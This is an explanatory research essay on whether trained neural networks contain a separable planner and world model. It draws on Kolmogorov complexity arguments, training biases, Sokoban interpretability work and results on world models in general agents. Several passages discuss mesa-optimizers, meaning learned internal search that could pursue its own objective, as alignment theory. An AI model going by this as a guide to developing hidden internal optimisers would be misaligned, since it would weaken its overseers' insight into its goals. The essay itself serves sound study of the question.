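A commenter objected that the post greatly overestimates how many circuits fit into a network, because the weights set the limit. This agrees with the constructions for circuits in superposition, where capacity grows with the number of weights. The commenter expected shorter circuits that trigger one another in series, and thought that a large enough structure of these could be very agentic. Such a system would reuse many small pieces, none of which would be a planner on its own. The post's author acknowledged that long written reasoning allows much more serial computation, and had not worked out how this affects the argument.

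*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) suggests a way to distinguish a general planner from a store of heuristics. On this theory, a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks, so a task's rarity should predict success better for models than for people. The standard example is chmess, which is chess with slightly altered rules. An agent with a general planner could update its world model with the new rules and then plan as before. An agent that relies on chess heuristics should do much worse, because many of them would no longer apply. Ruthenis's argument favours the planner only to the extent that training includes tasks like chmess.

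### What search costs to run

Ivan Vendrov accepts that a search can be the shortest program for a task, but he objects that training doesn't select for the shortest program.

Description length doesn't account for running time. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order, is probably one of the shortest sorting programs, but it is useless for long lists. Vendrov thinks people expect search partly because human programmers prefer short programs, which are easier to write and analyse, and because a programmer's time is usually worth more than a computer's. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and it works with a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in series, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for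 intermediate results. Training then adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answers within these limits.

On such a budget, search takes up computation and memory that the network could have used for a better policy. Gradient descent favours short programs far too weakly to compensate, if it favours them at all. Vendrov therefore thinks the result may well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

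To see how severe the limit can be, suppose a robot has four possible actions at each step and tries every twelve-step plan. There are $4^{12}$, or about 16.8 million, of these plans. At 1,000 operations each, checking them all takes 16.8 billion operations, more than three times the network's budget of 5 billion. But if the robot knows it has to pass the lift halfway, it can plan two six-step trips instead. Checking those 8,192 plans takes about 8 million operations. This is essentially Wentworth's reply, that good planners spend most of their effort on constraints and subproblems and rarely enumerate whole plans.

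The dense circuits in *Compressed Computation* illustrate how a tight budget shapes the solution. The paper restricted the number of neurons rather than program length, so the network learned a solution that had some error but needed fewer neurons. This solution used neurons more efficiently than the theoretical constructions when many inputs were active.

Vendrov's objection applies only to processes that evaluate candidates and pick the best, not to feedback control like that of a thermostat. He allows that training might still produce search in domains with few shortcuts, such as randomised mazes. He also thinks evolution is a misleading comparison, because it had to specify brains through a small genome and therefore selected for short descriptions.

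Hubinger and colleagues had already anticipated much of this. They expected a description-length penalty to favour mesa-optimizers and a running-time penalty to disfavour them, and they tentatively conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. They also noted that deep learning sets each weight directly, whereas evolution has to work through DNA. The two sides largely agree about what brevity favours but disagree about how strongly training selects for it.

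Vendrov commented that Wentworth's post had substantially raised his expectation of finding algorithms like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation they need. A* is a classic route-finding algorithm that uses heuristics to decide which subproblems to examine. He called general methods for generating heuristics a strong argument for expecting such algorithms. He thought the argument from recursion was even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which can apply the same weights repeatedly.

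*Searching for Search* explains why recurrence matters. Without it, the layers of a standard transformer have separate weights, so if a search needs the same subroutine at several stages of one prediction, the network has to learn a separate copy for each. If the 5,000-bit planner needed six copies, the threshold would rise from 14 tasks to 27. If the world model needed six copies as well, it would rise to 79. But the number of copies doesn't grow with the number of tasks, because different tasks can use the same copies on different runs.

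Recurrence is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2022. Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, reusing the same weights for every word. Musat (2026) notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that this lets a transformer, in principle, run any program.

### Whether training favours short programs

Wentworth expects compact policies because more settings of the weights produce them, which makes training more likely to find them. The fewer parameters a policy needs, the more are free to vary. For example, in a network of 1,000 parameters with 16 possible values each, a policy that fixes 300 parameters has $16^{700}$ settings and one that fixes 400 has $16^{600}$, so the first is $2^{400}$ times as common. This resembles weighting each program $p$ by $2^{-|p|}$, but it counts parameters in a particular network, where a repeated subroutine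 may need several copies.

In the comments, Vendrov said the argument did not hold for the networks of the time. He understood the standard explanation to be that networks generalise because of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each training step. This leads to a low L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) rather than a low Kolmogorov complexity. He also pointed to distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one. If most of GPT-3's parameters were free to vary, he would expect distillation to shrink it by a factor of 10 to 100, but he said that in practice models shrank by a factor of about two before their performance dropped dramatically.

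Lucius Bushnaq, later a co-author of *Circuits in Superposition*, replied that having half the directions free is already a lot. The free directions might also not line up with individual parameters, so it might not be possible to remove one parameter per free direction. Some of his calculations connected the number and size of a network's independent features with the volume of weights around a solution. He thought this hinted at a rough equivalence between low norm and low complexity, though he wasn't sure this was Kolmogorov complexity. Vendrov answered that such an equivalence would definitely be a crux for him.

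Musat has since proved an equivalence for one kind of network, a looped transformer whose weights have fixed precision. If $\delta$ is the step between neighbouring weight values and $\theta$ is the list of weights, then for any function $f$ that a program can compute on every input,

$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p}\sim\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}.$$

With $p=2$, the numerator on the left is the sum of the squared weights. The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. The logarithm appears because a weight's value encodes only a few bits, while its position among the possible connections can encode many more. By this formula, a million-bit program needs about 50,000 nonzero weights and a 100,000-bit program about 6,000. So when two programs differ enough in length, the shorter one has the lower norm.

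The theorem supports Bushnaq's side of the exchange in principle, but it concerns the best possible weights and doesn't show that gradient descent finds them. Convergence to the limit may also be very slow. The construction in Musat's proof uses about 375,000 nonzero weights to store a million-bit program, over seven times the number the formula gives, so the result is too coarse to distinguish between programs that differ by a few thousand bits. The theorem also doesn't save the volume argument, because if one draws the weights of ever wider looped networks independently at random, either almost none of the networks have a small norm, or almost all of them never output anything.

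Vendrov's view seems to fit ordinary networks without loops better. Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates a network's smallest norm to the size of the smallest logic circuit that approximates the same function. Circuit size measures computation, so a low norm in such a network favours functions that take little computation, which may not have short programs. Circuit size is also one of the measures on which Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that a mesa-optimizer would lose.

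*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) gives more direct evidence about volume. It studies small image classifiers whose weights can only be 1 or −1, and estimates how accurate most of the weight settings that fit every training image are on new images. Trained on 30 handwritten digits, the basic network classified 58.7% of new images correctly after gradient descent, while a typical random setting that fitted the same 30 classified 28.5% correctly. With 600 training images, the figures were 88.5% and 75.0%. The gap shrank as the training data grew in most comparisons, though not all.

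Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's own biases matter most when data is scarce, and that the network's architecture matters more as data increases. Volume therefore plays a role in generalisation, at least in small binary networks, but they measured accuracy, not program length.

They also describe work from 2019 and 2025 in which randomly chosen networks computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. But that result covers only which functions the networks compute, and a network can compute a simple function by a long and tangled method, as the 50-neuron ReLU network did.

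Even among functions, gradient descent's preference for simplicity doesn't always match program length. For example, a short program can report whether an odd number of ten chosen bits, out of 1,000, are ones. It needs only a short rule and about 78 bits to specify which ten. Yet functions of this kind are a standard hard case for gradient descent, although *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which suitable input distributions make them learnable. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that transformers prefer simple functions so strongly that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy data sets. An agent with such a strong preference might settle for following walls when a planner would do better.

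The case for reusing a planner in the shortest program is therefore strong if the program's tasks are numerous, varied and too demanding for a few simple rules. The case is weaker for a trained network, because it is unclear how strongly training favors short programs and because search must fit within limited computation. A network may still learn to reuse a planning method because it works in unfamiliar situations. But neither case requires the planner to be a separate component. The 14-task sum is the same whether its 25,000 shared bits contain a separate planner and world model or a single procedure that mixes the two.

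## Can a planner and a world model be shared but not separate?

A procedure that mixes planning with modelling is easy to write. Alex Flint gave one in the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, where Wentworth asked for a planner and a world model with a boundary around each. Flint's agent reaches the same plan as an agent with both parts, but never stores a world model.

### Planning without a stored model

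Flint's procedure works like this:

1. Start with any plan.
2. Draw some world models at random.
3. Score each model by how well it fits the data.
4. For each model, find the small change that would improve the plan fastest if that model were true (a gradient step). Make all these changes, each in proportion to its model's score.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the post robot must choose where to wait for a trolley in a corridor 10 metres long. Its plan is one number, $p$, the distance from the west end. Model A predicts that the trolley will arrive at the west end, and model B predicts the east end. The loss from waiting at $p$ is the squared distance to the trolley. Yesterday's observations had probability 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, and the robot has no other reason to prefer either model.

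An agent that models before it plans turns these scores into probabilities, 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and stores them. It then minimises $0.75p^2+0.25(p-10)^2$, which gives $p=2.5$.

Flint's agent starts somewhere, say at $p=5$. The gradients of the two costs are $2p$ and $2(p-10)$, so with a step size of 0.25 the new plan is

$$p-0.25\,\bigl[0.6\cdot 2p+0.2\cdot 2(p-10)\bigr]=0.6p+1.$$

The plan moves from 5 to 4, then to 3.4, 3.04 and 2.82, and reaches 2.52 after ten steps. Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance to 2.5. The agent discards the scores after every step, so the probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 never appear in its memory. If it drew only one model per step, the plan would jump around 2.5 and settle only if the steps shrank over time.

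Flint grants that this generally takes more computation. Over ten steps, his agent scores two models ten times each, while the agent that models first scores each of them once. Flint's agent could store the scores instead of recomputing them, but a table of scores is a probability distribution over world models, which the procedure was meant to avoid.

Nobody has shown that the mixed program is shorter, either. Both programs need code to draw models, score them and improve a plan, and the mixed one leaves out little more than the instructions for storing the scores. It removes the stored world model, but its source still has one step that scores and another that plans. Only a model and a number pass between them, so a reader could still split the program there. Another commenter, Q Home, similarly asked whether the modelling had really stopped being independent of the planning. Flint thought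 the two would be very hard to tell apart in machine code and suspected that he could entangle them further, but he didn't write out that version.

In a later reply, Flint concluded that the best agents can't be the neatly separated ones, because every separated agent has a tangled counterpart that reaches an equally good plan in the long run. But by his own account, the separated agent uses less computation, and we don't know which of the two has the shorter program.

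He left open whether the most computationally efficient version must separate modelling from planning, a question he thought was very interesting. One of his examples suggests that it might. A central computer sends out robots that follow simple policies. Each day it keeps the policies that collected the most of some resource and sends out more robots with similar policies. It is hard to say where this system has a world model. To speed it up, the computer can use video from the robots to train a predictor of a policy's likely outcome, then search for policies with good predictions. This performance improvement gives the system an obvious world model and an obvious planner.

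Compilers, on the other hand, often remove boundaries to make programs faster. A boundary saves time when it lets a system do some work once and reuse the result, but it wastes time when the system has to cross it very often.

### Fusing a planner with its map

The standard way to remove such a boundary automatically is partial evaluation, which Yoshihiko Futamura applied to interpreters in 1971. Suppose a program takes two inputs and we already know one of them. A partial evaluator does all the work that depends only on the known input and returns a new program that takes only the other. For example, given a program that raises $x$ to the power $n$ and the value $n = 3$, it can return the program $x\cdot x\cdot x$.

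An interpreter carries out a program's instructions on some data. If we fix the program, partial evaluation returns a version of the interpreter that no longer has to read or decode instructions. Futamura realised that this amounts to compiling the program. The post robot's route-finder similarly takes a map and a destination, and the map rarely changes. If we specialise the route-finder to one building, the general instruction "examine every neighbour of this room" becomes, for the east stairwell, code that examines the particular rooms next to it. The call to neighbours(room) disappears, and no part of the new program is just the map or just the search.

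Programmers usually do this for speed. Whether it also makes the program shorter depends on how much each piece of the fixed input expands. Let the interpreter take $I$ bits, and let the program have $k$ instructions that take $i$ bits each before specialisation and $e$ bits after it. The separate version takes $I+ki$ bits and the fused one $ke$, so if $e$ is larger than $i$, the fused version is shorter when

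$$k<\frac{I}{e-i}.$$

If an interpreter takes 3,000 bits and fusing expands each instruction from 10 bits to 40, fusing gives a shorter program only below 100 instructions. A program of 50 instructions takes 3,500 bits with its interpreter and 2,000 bits fused, while one of 200 instructions takes 5,000 bits with its interpreter and 8,000 fused. This is the break-even count again, with the interpreter as the shared routine. Fusing can save more than the formula suggests if the program never uses most of the interpreter's features, since the partial evaluator drops them. It can also make the program much longer than the formula suggests. If $n$ is 1,000 in the power program, writing out the loop gives 999 multiplications.

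*How complex are myopic imitators* considers the reverse move. It suggests that a large program in an inefficient language can become an interpreter for a more suitable language plus a much shorter program, and that a trained model might contain an internal interpreter for this reason. On this view, pressure for brevity would undo the fusion whenever the fixed part is large.

A program can also store the planner and the map separately, along with a partial evaluator that fuses them when the program starts. If the partial evaluator takes 2,000 bits, the fused program has a description at most about 2,000 bits longer than the planner and the map together, however large and tangled it is in memory. This is the reverse of the packed files considered earlier, which were entangled in text but modular in operation. Finding a tangled computation therefore doesn't show that its shortest description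 is tangled too.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This theorem may seem to settle the question in favour of a separate world model.

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach room 12, then be in the lift at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.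 The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Let $P$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that an observer can work out an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's policy alone, with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

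The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose we want to know how often the lift arrives promptly when the post robot presses the button, and the true probability is 0.7. We give the robot a goal it can satisfy in two ways. It can turn left first, and then the lift must arrive promptly on at most $r$ of the next ten presses. Or it can turn right first, and then the lift must arrive promptly on more than $r$ of them. A perfect robot picks whichever way is more likely to succeed. The chance of at most six prompt arrivals is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the robot turns right for every $r$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. We see it switch at 7, divide by ten, and estimate the probability as 0.7.

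Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. A lift with a true probability of 0.73 would make the robot switch at the same point. A robot that is good but not optimal may also choose wrongly when the two chances are close, which makes the switching point less clear. With $P=0.7$, $\delta=0.1$ and a depth of 101, the bound on the error is about 0.07. For a rare event with $P=0.01$, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent needn't have learned that the event can happen. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can learn anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if it is optimal.

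They tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that can't see the full state. It requires $\delta$ to be below one half, since otherwise an agent could toss a coin at every choice and reveal nothing. It also shows that for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, although the original proof uses goals with a huge number of them.

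None of this implies that the agent has a separate world model. The method uses only the agent's behaviour, so it gives the same result for any two agents with the same policy. If the robot with a map and a route-finder and the robot with the list of mixed rules always behave alike, the observer recovers the same probabilities from both. The method would also work on an agent built on Flint's procedure, if it was competent enough, and on a giant table with a row for every goal and history. The recovered model, like the map that an observer could reconstruct from the post robot's trips, limits how short a competent policy can be, but not how the policy is organised.

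A remark by Cifuentes further weakens the link to planning. The goals in his proof have no deadline, so after the first choice an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until the right situations come up. It needs only the probability in question and enough arithmetic to compare two chances. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

The revised version of *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) says its theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The conference version said that general agents "are" world models, and the revision says that they "contain" them, but neither verb is meant to describe a separate part. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for everything from video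 generators to learned simulators, and that one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model. We have to look inside the agent to find out whether its model is a separate part.

### What a trained planner looks like inside

The most detailed work so far is on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. The networks use an architecture called DRC, which runs the same three layers three times before each move. They learned by model-free reinforcement learning, so they were rewarded for good play but were neither given a world model nor explicitly trained to learn one.

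In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a network plans. The usual definition of planning assumes an explicit world model, so they used three conditions instead: the agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

Bush and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read two things from the network's memory of each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Probes given a single square's memory did nearly as well as probes also given the memory of neighbouring squares, so the network stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns. When the researchers altered these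 representations, the network's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In an earlier study of a similar network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the stored plan predicted moves about 50 steps ahead.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. They classed 59 of these as path channels, which hold the plan. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box (or the player) will move right from there. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's solve rate dropped by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% when they did the same to the other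 37 channels, and 41.3% when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random.

The network builds its plan with small grids of weights, called kernels, that it applies at every square. Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target, and the "right" channel is active at the box. A kernel activates the same channel one square further right, where the box would be after the push. The next application extends the path by another square. Other kernels extend the path around corners, and others extend it backwards from the target. Walls put negative values into the path channels. The same kernels spread these values back along the path, which erases it and allows another route to replace it. If a box has two possible routes, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other.

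The network's plan is in its path channels, which change from moment to moment. Its model of what a push does is in the kernels, which stay fixed after training. But the kernels are also the planner. The weight that records where a box goes when pushed right also adds the next push to the plan. The network's preference for short routes is in the kernels too. They extend a path by only a few squares at a time, so a shorter route usually connects first and is chosen.

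The kernels are shared, since the network uses the same ones at every square, for every box, and on every pass. But the network has no channel between a model and a planner where we could separate them, and changing what a push does would probably require changing how the network plans as well. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. If they are right, the network performs search but still fails Wentworth's test.

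Other parts of the network have clearer boundaries. Eight channels mostly record where the targets, the boxes and the player are. Four more extract the next action from the path channels, and another four spread it across the board for the last layer to read. By altering those last four channels, researchers made the network take the action they chose 99.7% of the time. The plan therefore affects the player's actions through something close to an interface, with one channel for each direction.

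We can't generalise much from one game. The architecture forces the network to use the same weights at every square, so its designers built in some of the sharing. The rules of Sokoban are also local and never change, and the network has only one kind of goal, so it has no other use for its model of pushing. An agent that had to predict, explain and plan with the same facts would have more use for a model it could consult separately. The analysis is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues found only parts of a model of the game's rules and couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, although they found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained independently.

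### The case for clean interfaces

Thane Ruthenis argued in 2022 that we should expect something tidier. He imagines a customer who can supply resources and an artist who can make sculptures. To order a sculpture, the customer must send a message that picks out one of those the artist could make, and the artist must reply with a message that picks out the resources needed. If there are only a few possible sculptures, they can number them, as long as each number always refers to the same sculpture. If there are too many to number, they can describe a sculpture piece by piece, with details such as the number of figures and the expression on each face. The messages then have a regular structure, which Ruthenis calls a data format.

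He thinks that two specialised modules in a trained network are in the same position, so they will develop a consistent format too. He expects the world model and the planner to share a format for communicating in both directions, since the planner may also add new concepts to the world model. He expects the planner to have another format for communicating with itself, because long-term planning requires it to understand its own earlier thoughts. One commenter added that it would probably be easier for a third module to learn a format already in use than for the others to learn a new one.

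Ruthenis makes an exception for heuristics that fire only in particular situations. Each learns to read some part of the world model, and he expects each to do so in its own way, without a common input format. This may well involve less overhead for small heuristics, since a rule that depends only on whether the lift is working can read that fact directly instead of going through a general query format. Shared formats are more useful to a part that makes many different queries, as a general planner does.

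The argument assumes two specialised modules that need to cooperate. It seems right that messages between such modules must keep a stable meaning, but the argument gives no reason for the modules to exist, and the Sokoban network has a consistent format without them. A "right" channel means the same thing at every square, and on each pass the kernels read the plan they wrote on the previous pass. This is very like the format Ruthenis expects a planner to use with itself, but here the procedure that reads and writes it also contains the model. A consistent format inside an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent keeps its model and its planner separate.

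### Combining two near-shortest programs

Two near-shortest programs for the same data may have quite different parts, just as a physical and a psychological model of a person do. In *Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs*, Wentworth shows that such programs can be reconciled in one kind of case.

Suppose two programs produce the same data $x$ in about the fewest possible bits, and both work in two stages. The first program generates an intermediate string $S_1$, which might be a library for simulating physics, and then generates $x$ from it. The second does the same with $S_2$, which might be a library for modelling people's beliefs and preferences. Ignoring logarithmic terms, we have

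$$K(x)\approx K(S_1)+K(x\mid S_1)\approx K(S_2)+K(x\mid S_2).$$

By the chain rule, $K(S_1)+K(x\mid S_1)$ is the length of the shortest program for $S_1$ and $x$ together, so producing $S_1$ as well as $x$ takes almost no extra bits. Applying the chain rule in the other order gives

$$K(S_1\mid x)\approx 0,$$

and the same is true of $S_2$. Putting the two short programs side by side gives $K(S_1,S_2\mid x)\approx 0$. The three strings together are then no more complex than $x$ alone, and one more use of the chain rule gives

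$$K(x)\approx K(S_1,S_2)+K(x\mid S_1,S_2).$$

So there is a third near-shortest program, which first generates both intermediates and then generates the data from the pair. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ have no information in common, the program can reuse the original code for each.

Suppose $x$ takes 10,000 bits, and the independent intermediates $S_1$ and $S_2$ take 3,000 and 4,000. The first program needs 7,000 bits for its second stage, and the second program needs 6,000. The combined program uses 7,000 bits for the two intermediates together, which leaves 3,000 for its last stage.

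In this example, the shortest combined program can't generate both intermediates, throw one away and carry on as before, as one commenter suggested it could. A program that ignored $S_2$ would take 3,000 + 4,000 + 7,000 = 14,000 bits, which is far longer than the shortest. A reply on the post argued that the same is true for independent intermediates in general, because the last stage has to be much shorter than either of the original ones.

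Another objection is harder to answer. The last stage has to use the information in both strings, but it may not use them as libraries. It could get its 3,000 bits by brute enumeration. In the standard proof of the chain rule, a program lists everything of limited complexity that fits the strings it already has, then uses a number to pick one item from the list. Here it would run every program of up to about 10,000 bits, keep the outputs that begin with $S_1$ and $S_2$, and use its 3,000 bits to specify which of them contains $x$. It would use the two strings only to narrow down the list, and would never call a function from the physics library or look up what anyone believes. The commenter suggested that for some data, every near-shortest combined program might be of this kind.

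Such a program would also take extremely long to run, so we might hope to exclude it with a time limit, but then the derivation may fail. Kabanets and Kolokolova (2026) explain in *Kolmogorov’s Approach to P vs. NP* that the chain rule for programs with limited running time is an unproven hypothesis. Wentworth uses the doubtful half of the rule to recover the intermediates from the data. Suppose a program picks two large prime numbers and multiplies them to produce $x$. The primes have almost no complexity given $x$, because a short program can find them by trying every possible factor. But if the primes are very large, no known program for an ordinary computer can find them in a reasonable time.

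The result also assumes that both programs have two self-contained stages, so it doesn't apply to a program like the Sokoban network's, in which no intermediate string is just the model. Wentworth accepts that it is a toy result even for modular programs, because the best compressions of real data would probably start by defining a new language or some libraries, and their other parts wouldn't work alone. He hopes that a related idea, natural latents, can deal with this. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* develops the idea for a collection of items, where a program reconstructs each item from a common summary and a short string specific to that item. If two summaries satisfy the theorem's conditions, a short program can compute either from the other. One condition is that the summary and the items' own strings together are about as short as possible. The post points out that a summary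 can meet this condition trivially by containing a minimal description of the whole collection, with each item's own string giving only its number in the list. Every item then depends on the same summary, which could be as tangled inside as any other shortest program.
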